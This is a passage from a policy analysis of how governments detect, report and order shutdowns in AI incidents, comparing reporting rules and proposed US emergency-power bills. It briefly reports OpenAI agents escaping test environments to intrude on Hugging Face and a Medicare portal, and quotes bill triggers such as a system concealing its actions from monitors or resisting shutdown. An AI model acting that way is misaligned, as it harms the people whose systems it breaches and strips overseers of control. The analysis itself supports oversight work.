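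More guidance is coming. The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 told NIST to help include AI in existing incident response. At a workshop in May 2026, two NIST staff members proposed separate work on attacks against AI systems and on harm that AI causes through misuse or malfunction (Raunak and Cihon, 2026, *AI Incident Management*). They were still asking whether existing guidance was sufficient. The October practices partly cover the second kind of incident, mainly for agents in training or testing.

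A more basic weakness, which CNAS identified in 2025, is that most of the technical expertise is in a handful of companies, and the agencies that would have to work together in an emergency have too few connections with those companies and with one another. CNAS recommended that CISA involve AI companies in rewriting its response playbooks, and that the government hold regular exercises and review each incident afterwards. Closer connections would have been useful on 12 June, when officials and Anthropic argued by telephone for an afternoon.

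### Three sets of deadlines

Developers have, or will soon have, a legal duty to report some AI incidents in California, New York and the European Union.

| | California | New York | European Union |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who reports | Developers of frontier models | Large developers of frontier models | Providers of the most capable general-purpose models |
| What starts the clock | Discovering a critical safety incident | Determining that a safety incident has occurred | Learning that the model was involved in a serious incident |
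| Time allowed | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days under the code of practice |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation, for large developers only | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| In effect | Since 1 January 2026 | From 1 January 2027 | Duty since August 2025, fines since August 2026 |

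The European AI Act requires only that providers report serious incidents "without undue delay". Fixed deadlines come from a voluntary code that companies can follow to show that they comply. The code allows two days for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure and five for a serious cybersecurity breach, according to Zhang and colleagues. It allows ten days for a death and 15 for other serious harm. Meta declined to sign the code, so it must report without undue delay but has no fixed deadlines.

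The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) counts the theft of a model or a loss of control as a critical safety incident only if somebody dies or is injured. It also counts harm from a catastrophic risk, and a model deceiving its developer to escape controls in a way that materially raises such a risk. A risk is catastrophic if it could cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. OpenAI's agents are not known to have injured anyone at Hugging Face or Services Australia, so the company may have had no duty to report either intrusion to the state.

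All three deadlines run from when the developer learns something, so none of them speeds up detection. A California Legislature analysis of the bill describes the 15 days as starting at the incident, but the act counts them from its discovery. The difference is large, since OpenAI took up to 54 days to find the Medicare breach. A firm deadline could still have sped up reporting after the discovery. If the portal had been European and the five-day rule had applied, OpenAI's report would have been due by 17 August, 24 days before it wrote to Services Australia. But the report would have gone to the EU's AI Office, and someone there would have had to warn the agency that ran the portal.

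### What happens to a report

The Future Society, a non-profit group that works on AI governance, says that "reporting is not response". A reporting duty covers notification, the second of the six stages. Somebody must then read the report, judge how serious the incident is, choose a measure and have the power to order it.

In California the reports go to the Office of Emergency Services, which also coordinates the response to wildfires and earthquakes. According to the California Legislature's text, the office may pass them to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies after considering trade secrets and security. The act sets no deadline for the office to investigate and does not let it order a developer to stop a model. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* finds it unclear what consequences a report will have.

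The public cannot obtain the reports through records requests (CalMatters, 2025). The office must send the legislature its first yearly summary by 1 January 2027 under Section 22757.13 of California's Business and Professions Code.

Incident reports can help authorities respond to an emergency or prevent a repeat, and these purposes need different deadlines. If the number of affected systems doubled every 12 hours, it would quadruple in the 24 hours California allows for imminent danger and grow 64-fold in the 72 hours New York allows. After 15 days, it would probably be too late to contain the incident. However, a developer can explain much more in 15 days than in one, and regulators need that explanation to prevent a repeat. Health services report a suspected outbreak within a day and send the details later. The European code comes closest to this approach, with a short first report followed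 by updates.

### China's emergency system

China's national emergency plan covers AI security, and the Emergency Response Law behind it divides the work into prevention, monitoring, response and recovery. In September 2025 the country's cybersecurity standards committee issued guidelines that apply these phases to generative AI. According to Zhang and colleagues, the guidelines sort incidents into ten categories and four levels of severity, and recommend automatic monitoring of a model's inputs and outputs. Companies must also register public-facing models that could influence public opinion and pass a security assessment before release. Registration gives officials a list of many of the providers they might need to call.

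The rules are better developed for harmful content and ordinary security problems than for catastrophes. Zhang and colleagues, who want China to require developers to plan for dangerous capabilities, write that the system still needs much technical work before it could handle a catastrophe.

China's deadlines for reporting serious cybersecurity incidents are much shorter than the Western deadlines for reporting AI incidents. Since November 2025, operators of critical infrastructure have had one hour to report and most other network operators have had four. An intrusion by an AI agent would presumably count if it did enough damage.

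The first weeks of COVID-19 suggest that central direction can speed up a government's response. At about two in the morning on 23 January 2020, officials announced that Wuhan, a city of 11 million people, would close its transport links at ten. Few other governments could have done that in eight hours. But three weeks earlier the city's police had reprimanded a doctor, Li Wenliang, for warning colleagues about the disease, and the mayor later said on television that he had needed authorisation to release information. After the SARS epidemic of 2003, China had built an electronic system so that hospitals could report dangerous infections directly to national officials, but local officials could still delay reports when they feared the consequences.

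In an AI incident, Beijing could probably issue orders to a domestic developer or network company sooner than Washington could, and with less risk of a lawsuit. There is no similar reason to expect China to detect an incident sooner. A manager who has one hour to report a serious incident can avoid the deadline by deciding that the incident isn't serious. The government also can't recall copies of the open-weight models that Chinese developers have already published.

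### Australia and Britain

Australia assigns each kind of emergency to a minister and a department. For a cyber incident, the cybersecurity minister leads and the Department of Home Affairs coordinates. Under the National AI Plan of December 2025, the government will handle AI incidents within this framework. Open Forum's *Australia needs an AI crisis plan*, by two staff of the charity Good Ancestors, argues that AI incidents fit the framework badly. The framework defines a cyber incident as one affecting the confidentiality, integrity or availability of systems or data. If someone uses a model to learn how to make a biological weapon, none of these is affected. Treating that as a cyber incident could bring the wrong people into the response, and the AI developers and data centre operators who understand the problem may never have dealt with Australia's emergency managers. The article calls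 for a separate AI plan that states who may authorise what.

The argument is sound for weapons and for models that copy themselves. But the Medicare breach, in which an agent took non-public data from a government server, fits the cyber definition well, and the national cyber coordinator still did not hear about it until nine days after OpenAI's email. A new category of emergency would not have shortened that delay, though a rule on whom to tell, and by when, might have. The taskforce that the government set up after the breach could propose such a rule.

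In Britain, the department responsible for a subject leads the response to emergencies in that area. When several departments are involved, the Cabinet Office brings ministers together in meetings known as COBR. The natural lead for an AI emergency is the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which contains the AI Security Institute. The institute tests frontier models and has some of the world's best government experts, but it cannot order a company to withdraw a model.

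The Civil Contingencies Act 2004 gives British ministers broad authority to make temporary regulations when an event threatens serious damage to human welfare, the environment or national security and existing law is not enough. The regulations lapse after seven days unless Parliament approves them, and after 30 days in any case. Ministers could probably use this power to shut down a British data centre the same day. American officials would need a court order or a strained reading of electricity law to do that. Nobody has tested the British power, since the government passed a separate act for COVID-19 instead. It would also do little about a model running on servers in the United States, where most of the models British people use come from.

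### Twenty-four countries compared

Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2026) looked for public evidence of preparedness in 24 countries, including the United States, China, Australia, Britain, India and Brazil. Their November report, *Frontier AI Safety and Governance*, was written for the World Internet Conference, an organisation based in China. They placed each country in one of five tiers on each of 22 indicators, and they treat the top two tiers as "relatively stable arrangements".

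| Indicator | Countries in the top two tiers |
| --- | --- |
| Monitoring and identifying risks | About two-thirds |
| Responding to incidents, recovering and reviewing | About 40 per cent |
| Reporting incidents and near misses | About a quarter |
| Sharing warnings and holding exercises across borders | Under 30 per cent |

About 16 of the countries watch for AI risks in some organised way, while only nine or ten have comparable arrangements for responding. High-income countries did better overall. Qiao and colleagues do not add up the scores or rank individual countries.

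The test for incident response is fairly easy to pass. A country reaches the second tier if it has an emergency plan that covers AI, some arrangement for coordination, recovery or review, and either one exercise with an AI scenario or one real incident handled since 2024. The criteria don't include speed, so a country that has never held an exercise could pass even if it handled its only incident very slowly. But Qiao and colleagues counted only what they could find in public by 31 August 2026, so some governments may have better plans that they keep secret.

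A checklist also can't show whether a plan would work in a particular emergency. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (2026) instead rates a government's capabilities against crisis scenarios.

### What governments have rehearsed

In June 2024 CISA held the first federal tabletop exercise on an AI security incident. More than 50 experts from agencies and companies spent four hours talking through an imagined emergency, without touching real systems. A second exercise that September dealt with an incident in the financial sector. CISA used the discussions to write a playbook, published in January 2025, on how companies and agencies can share information voluntarily. The playbook's definition of an incident, which Raunak and Cihon reproduce, concerns attacks that compromise an AI system. The exercises therefore prepared people more for attacks on AI systems than for attacks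 carried out by them.

CISA also runs Cyber Storm, a large national exercise that tests how government and industry would handle a cyberattack. The 2024 exercise involved cloud computing services, which many organisations rent from the same few companies. CISA's *Cyber Storm IX After Action Report* (2024) found that organisations still had trouble linking their technical response to business decisions. It also found that companies might report attacks sooner if the government shared information more widely and quickly in return. Under the new AI rules, a developer that gets no information back from a regulator likewise has little reason to report before the deadline.

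RAND's exercise about a cyberattack by rogue AI agents came closer to a loss of control. Playing the president's advisers is good practice for the decision stage. Advisers who assume a foreign government is responsible may threaten or retaliate, which is useless against a program no government controls. But a discussion among advisers can't show whether the developer's night staff would answer a call or a data centre's landlord would obey an order. To find out, officials would have to phone the real companies without warning and time how long they took to shut down a test system.

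Exercises also do little good if nobody acts on the findings. In October 2016 Britain rehearsed its response to an influenza pandemic in an exercise called Cygnus and concluded that its plans could not cope with a severe one. When COVID-19 arrived, Britain had still not carried out most of the exercise's 22 recommendations in full.

### Warnings between countries

An agent can break into a server on another continent within minutes, so one government will often learn of an incident that another has to deal with. Cybersecurity teams already exchange technical warnings across borders, and Thailand's team circulated Hugging Face's disclosure within days. Channels for AI emergencies are newer and mostly untested. Qiao and colleagues suggest specialist contact points in each country, with agreed rules on when to escalate and how soon to respond. As a model for joint exercises, they cite the World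 Health Organization's Polaris II of April 2026, which tested how information and staff would move between countries in an outbreak.

In September 2026 the United States announced a regular dialogue on AI with China and a channel for AI incidents, as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). The channel could be valuable even if neither side shares technical details. A government under attack by an AI agent may suspect its rival, and a quick message that the agent escaped from a company's test could prevent retaliation. The message helps only if the sender knows that its own country's agent is responsible. After the Hugging Face intrusion began, OpenAI did not know for nine days that its agent was responsible.

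Six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on 9 November. They promised to share alerts about serious incidents but set no deadlines, The Next Web reported in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026). The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. The OpenAI and Anthropic signatures may matter more than the absence of the United States and China, since a developer usually learns of an incident first.

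A channel also works only if the other side is willing to answer. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, the US defence secretary asked the same day for a secure call with his Chinese counterpart, but the Chinese side declined.

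## Proposed reforms and the delays they would shorten

By early December 2026, members of Congress had proposed at least five measures that would let officials block or stop a dangerous AI model, and California's governor had recommended a similar power for the state. None had become law. Most of this effort goes into legal authorisation, although that step took only an afternoon in June, when the Commerce Department took two Claude models offline. In the intrusions by OpenAI's agents, most of the delay came from noticing the problem and telling someone who could act. A dedicated power would still be useful, because export law is poorly suited to cases where a model causes harm without any foreign user.

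### Getting a report to someone who can act

Several of the proposals would widen reporting duties. On 18 November, the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) announced the state's recommendations, which include expanded incident reports. In Congress, a revised version of Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would also cover near misses. Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers*, a commentary for risk managers, describes that version as adding civil penalties for near misses.

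The alerts OpenAI received before the Hugging Face intrusion are the best argument for collecting near misses. The value of such reports became clear in aviation in December 1974, when a TWA crew misunderstood a clearance to descend and flew into a Virginia mountain, killing 92 people. Six weeks earlier, a United crew had nearly done the same. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA. Since 1976, NASA has collected confidential reports of such errors, and the FAA usually waives the penalty for an accidental violation if the pilot reports it within ten days.

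Fining developers for the near misses themselves would give engineers a reason not to look for them. It would be better to fine a company for hiding a near miss or reporting it late. Immunity shouldn't extend to a developer that keeps restarting a test after several warnings.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would give a developer 15 days to report an incident after learning of it. But the government could use the bill's emergency power only after finding that an incident has occurred, and the developer could lawfully withhold the evidence needed for that finding during those 15 days. Requiring developers to make a short call promptly and send details later would shorten this delay.

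Governments would need a desk staffed around the clock to take calls about AI incidents. American nuclear plants must notify the Nuclear Regulatory Commission within an hour of declaring an emergency, and the Commission's operations centre is always staffed. OpenAI's email to Services Australia waited almost 36 hours in a public inbox. Staffing one desk at all times takes 168 hours a week, or a little over four full-time people before holidays and sickness, so a government could easily afford it. The person on duty would also need every large developer's telephone number and the authority to wake a minister.

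The office of Sen. Adam Schiff (2026) announced a bipartisan bill in July that would let developers share information about AI security threats and coordinate their responses, with protections against anti-competitive behaviour. The bill would remove a legal worry, but it would not have connected OpenAI with Hugging Face any sooner, because neither company knew that its case involved the other.

None of these reforms helps with an incident that nobody has noticed, such as the Medicare breach in its first weeks.

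### Deciding in advance what counts as an emergency

Chatham House, a foreign policy institute in London, recommends emergency powers that take effect automatically under predefined conditions. These would let officials demand data quickly, restrict a system temporarily and contact other governments. The proposed American triggers are vaguer. Bureau of AI points out that California's "emergency" and the "serious and immediate danger" in another federal proposal, the SAFE AI Act, require judgement rather than measurement.

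Nuclear plants show how specific a trigger can be. Each plant has a list of conditions, such as losing all outside electricity for 15 minutes or more, and each condition belongs to one of four emergency classes. Once readings show that a condition exists, a named manager on the shift has 15 minutes to declare the emergency, without waiting for headquarters.

A list of AI events that responders must treat as emergencies could include an agent reaching the internet from a sealed test, using a password nobody gave it, or copying a model's weights. With such a list, OpenAI's responders would have had to treat the takeover they found on 5 July as an emergency.

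Lists work less well for failures that nobody has imagined. The FAA's hijacking procedure in 2001 was designed for hijackers who wanted to land. Officials should be required to make a decision when a listed event occurs, but they should also be free to act when something alarming isn't on the list.

The AI Kill Switch Act defines four triggers:

- interference with a lawful instruction to shut a system down
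- unintended conduct that kills at least 10 people or does at least $100 million in economic damage
- a system concealing its capabilities, intentions or actions from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism
- a loss of control, which the bill defines as a system pursuing a goal its developer or operator did not intend

Read literally, the last of these could cover a minor error, such as a coding agent reorganising the wrong folder. But the bill also excludes anything that happens during structured testing. That exclusion might apply to the Hugging Face intrusion, which came to light days before the bill. According to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026), OpenAI described the intrusion as part of an internal evaluation. Government lawyers could reply that a test stops being structured once the agent has left its controlled environment, but they would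 have to argue this on the first night of an incident. Congress could avoid that argument by ending the exclusion whenever a system affects anything outside the test.

The bill also requires that an incident has already occurred. It would probably not have authorised the June order, because officials feared what a jailbreak might lead to but had no completed attack to cite. A higher threshold would make that problem worse. Anthropic has circulated a draft bill that applies only when 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage are at stake, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s proposed AI safety bill only kicks in if 50 deaths*. An agent stealing passwords would seldom meet that test while it was still easy to stop.

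### The power to order a shutdown

| Proposal | Legal status | Who could act | On what finding | Court review |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI Kill Switch Act | House bill, introduced 23 July | Homeland security secretary | A defined incident has occurred | Federal appeals court in Washington |
| FRONTIER Act, July version | House proposal, since revised | Commerce secretary | Imminent catastrophic risk | Federal trial court in Washington, then the appeals court |
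| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft of 2 December | Commerce secretary | Serious and immediate danger | Sponsors promise due process |
| California's recommendations | Advice that needs legislation | The state | An emergency | Not in the governor's summary |
| Senate draft | Under negotiation, no text by mid-September | Federal government | The model is unsafe to release | Federal court |

Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, sponsor the Kill Switch Act. PolicyRisk's *AI Kill Switch Act* lists the bill as still in committee. In August, Lieu urged Congress to pass it before the end of the year (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *‘AI Kill Switch’ bill needs to be passed this year*, 2026).

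The AI Kill Switch Act would let the homeland security secretary, acting through the director of CISA, order a company to cut off one account or all users, stop a model from running, or take some other proportionate step. The secretary would first consult the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence. The company would have to preserve the model's weights and activity records, warn users where practicable, and confirm that it had obeyed. CISA would then check by examining records or visiting the site. A company that disobeyed could face penalties of up to $20 million a day.

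The bill would improve on the June order, which required neither an internal shutdown nor any check on compliance. It might also have saved some of the hours officials spent on persuasion before sending Anthropic a letter.

The bill would do less about an AI agent run by a smaller business. It covers systems that cost more than $100 million in computing power to develop, and companies that earn at least $500 million a year from such systems and offer them to others. CISA could change those definitions by rule, but as written they would exclude the medium-sized hacking firm in the Brown University example, in which the developer has no control over the agent.

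The July version of the FRONTIER Act is better suited to danger inside a laboratory because it would let the commerce secretary suspend a model's development or internal use as well as its release. According to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), outside inspectors who found an imminent catastrophic risk would have to tell the secretary within 72 hours. That is a long delay for an imminent risk, though once notified, the secretary could issue a provisional order on preliminary evidence.

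Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer outlined the SAFE AI Act on 19 November, and Targeted News Service reported that they published draft text on 2 December. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) describes an emergency power to stop dangerous models. In *The strongest AI bills yet*, Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) consider the bill the strongest of the current House and Senate bills, partly because government evaluators would work inside AI companies. But the secretary would get the emergency power almost at once, while most other measures would wait 18 months. For much of that time, the secretary might lack the inside information needed to judge when to stop a model.

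*Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar have been negotiating a draft that would let the government block a model's release. That is a different power from stopping a system that is already running. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before any release. Neither release check would have stopped OpenAI's agents, because their main model was never meant for release.

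### Making an order take effect

A developer can be legally required to shut down a model but be unable to do it. California's current law does little about this. According to a 2025 California State Assembly analysis of the bill, developers would only have to disclose whether they could shut down a model, whereas SB 1047, which Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have required them to keep that ability. The new recommendations would require companies to have verified shutdown procedures.

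The Kill Switch Act would also require developers to be able to shut down their models, but it would not require regular tests of that ability. CISA would check only after an emergency order, which is too late if a developer has overlooked a running version of its model, as OpenAI did in July. Developers need a current list of every running copy of a model and every model derived from it, and inspectors need to compare that list with the computers actually in use.

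A useful drill would begin with an unannounced telephone call to the developer, who would then withdraw a harmless test model from every system that held it. An inspector would time the work and look for copies the developer had missed. Nuclear plants hold a full emergency exercise with local authorities every two years, observed by federal evaluators. Chatham House also recommends exercises, and circuit breakers that automatically interrupt a system when its output meets set conditions. Circuit breakers suit failures that happen too fast for a telephone call, but a badly tuned one could cause an outage, as CrowdStrike's automatic update did.

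Officials would also need help from people outside the company that built the model. They could arrange it through standing contracts with forensic firms and data centre engineers, with prices, security clearances and response times agreed beforehand. These firms would play the role that nearby road contractors played in Philadelphia. After Hurricane Katrina, Congress told the federal disaster agency, FEMA, to arrange similar contracts for emergency supplies and services. GAO later found that FEMA's strategy for using them was out of date, so such contracts need regular review too.

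Emergency hiring would be slower, but a reserve would avoid most of the delay. Estonia has a volunteer cyber defence unit whose members mostly hold ordinary technical jobs and train together for emergencies. A reserve for AI incidents would draw on people who work for the developers, so the government would have to keep them off cases involving their employers. Even a large reserve could not repair millions of neglected servers, because the owners, such as those of old PHP websites, would still have to give the responders access.

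Chatham House proposes that countries prepare agreements before a crisis and adopt them once there is political support. It cites the 2016 Kigali Amendment on refrigerant gases, for which the United States had a draft ready years earlier. A draft of this kind needs to settle the main duties in advance and include separate parts that governments can choose to fit the crisis. Even so, the Kigali Amendment took effect only in 2019. A draft treaty would speed up the rules that follow a disaster much more than the immediate response.

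For the first night of an incident, the same institute's proposal for rapid-response teams drawn from allied countries' AI safety institutes is more useful. Those institutes already test models together, but they would still need permission to enter one another's networks. Lawyers could draft that permission now, along with template court orders and promises to protect cooperating landlords from lawsuits. In 1976, swine flu vaccine was held up for 98 days until a law provided similar protection from lawsuits.

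### Lifting an order

The AI Kill Switch Act sets no end date for an order and no conditions for lifting it. Anthropic faced the same problem in June, when the commerce secretary's letter included no standard for restoring its models. The July FRONTIER Act, as the Office of Rep. Trahan describes it, is better. A provisional order would expire after 45 days and a final one after 90, and renewing either would require a new finding. Each order would have to state the conditions for ending it, and the secretary would have to lift it once the company met them.

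Expiry alone would not have helped Anthropic, because the June controls lasted only 18 days. The written conditions might have helped, since the talks stalled over what the government wanted. A first order could also expire much sooner, perhaps after a week, as British emergency regulations do unless Parliament approves them. But a model could then become available again just because an official missed a deadline, so renewal should be quick when there is still evidence of a threat.

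Compensation gets less attention. The Kill Switch Act provides none, even for a hospital or business that did nothing wrong and lost a service it relied on. When American officials order a farmer's poultry killed to contain bird flu, the government pays for birds that are still alive but not for those the disease has already killed, so farmers gain by reporting early. A fund for AI shutdown orders could likewise pay customers for the cost of switching to a substitute, and pay developers only when the order turned out to be unjustified. Compensation would make it easier for officials to order a shutdown and for customers to accept one, though it would not restore the service any sooner.

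### Objections to shutdown powers

An administration could use a shutdown power to punish a company it dislikes, which is a reasonable worry given the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic before the June order. The AI Kill Switch Act offers limited protection against this. A company has 48 hours to ask the homeland security secretary to reconsider, but the order stays in force meanwhile. The secretary has five days to answer, and silence counts as a refusal. The company can also go to the appeals court, but the bill sets no deadline for the judges.

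Aviation law uses the same time limits with an independent reviewer. If the FAA suspends a pilot's or airline's certificate by emergency order, the holder has 48 hours to ask the National Transportation Safety Board to review whether there was an emergency, and the board must decide within five days. The pilot or airline stays grounded during the review. Giving an AI company the same right would not delay the containment of an incident.

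The July FRONTIER Act would also require the commerce secretary to justify the order at a hearing, and Congress would receive a copy. No other federal official could restrict a frontier model on grounds of imminent catastrophic risk. That might not prevent a repeat of June, since the government could say that its concern was foreign military intelligence. It would also mean that nobody else could act if the secretary were slow or unwilling. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, makes the related complaint that the company's draft could make a dangerous release harder to prevent than it is now.

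Officials who act early enough to be useful are certain to act on some false alarms, and the faster they can reverse a mistaken shutdown, the sooner it is reasonable to order one. Suppose a shutdown costs customers $50 million a day and would prevent $1 billion in damage if the danger is real. If officials can reverse a mistake within a day, the order is worth giving once the chance of real danger passes 5 per cent, which is $50 million divided by $1 billion. At that threshold, as many as 19 orders in 20 could be mistakes. If reversal takes 18 days, the cost rises to $900 million and officials should wait until they are 90 per cent sure.

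Shutdowns will become more harmful as hospitals, banks and utilities build AI models into their work, and a sudden one could do more harm than the fault itself. The AI Kill Switch Act addresses this by directing CISA to consider graduated measures, such as slowing a model, disabling one capability or moving customers to an earlier version. Anthropic's customers had an older model to fall back on in June. Important users should have to practise switching both to an older model and to a different developer's model, because an older version may share the flaw. Some will find that they have no adequate substitute, and officials need to know which ones before giving an order.

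State and federal officials could also disagree. Two shutdown orders rarely conflict, since a company can obey both. The difficult case is a California order to stop a model that the Defense Department wants to keep using. Federal law prevails if a company can't obey both governments, but a court might need days to decide whether the company can. Hashim and colleagues report that the SAFE, MONITOR and revised FRONTIER bills don't override stronger state laws. The Senate negotiators' September draft would have overridden them, according to Stan.

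Overriding state law would settle who is in charge, but could leave a gap in oversight. The advocacy group ARI objected that the July FRONTIER Act would override state rules immediately, while the private inspection system meant to replace some of them would take years to build. A narrower rule could let a state order stand until a named federal official confirms in writing that they are taking over the incident.

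Every protection described here could cause delay. The Kill Switch Act requires the secretary to consult two other senior officials, which could take five minutes or most of a day. On 11 September 2001, managers lost time because the people they needed were in meetings or on the wrong call. The law should name deputies and let the secretary act before consulting anyone if nobody answers. The July version of the FRONTIER Act sensibly lets the secretary skip advance notice when the risk is too urgent. Officials afraid of losing in court may give notice anyway, just as agencies write longer environmental reviews than the law requires. They would have less reason to do so if Congress made clear that judges should assess an emergency order by what the secretary knew when signing it.
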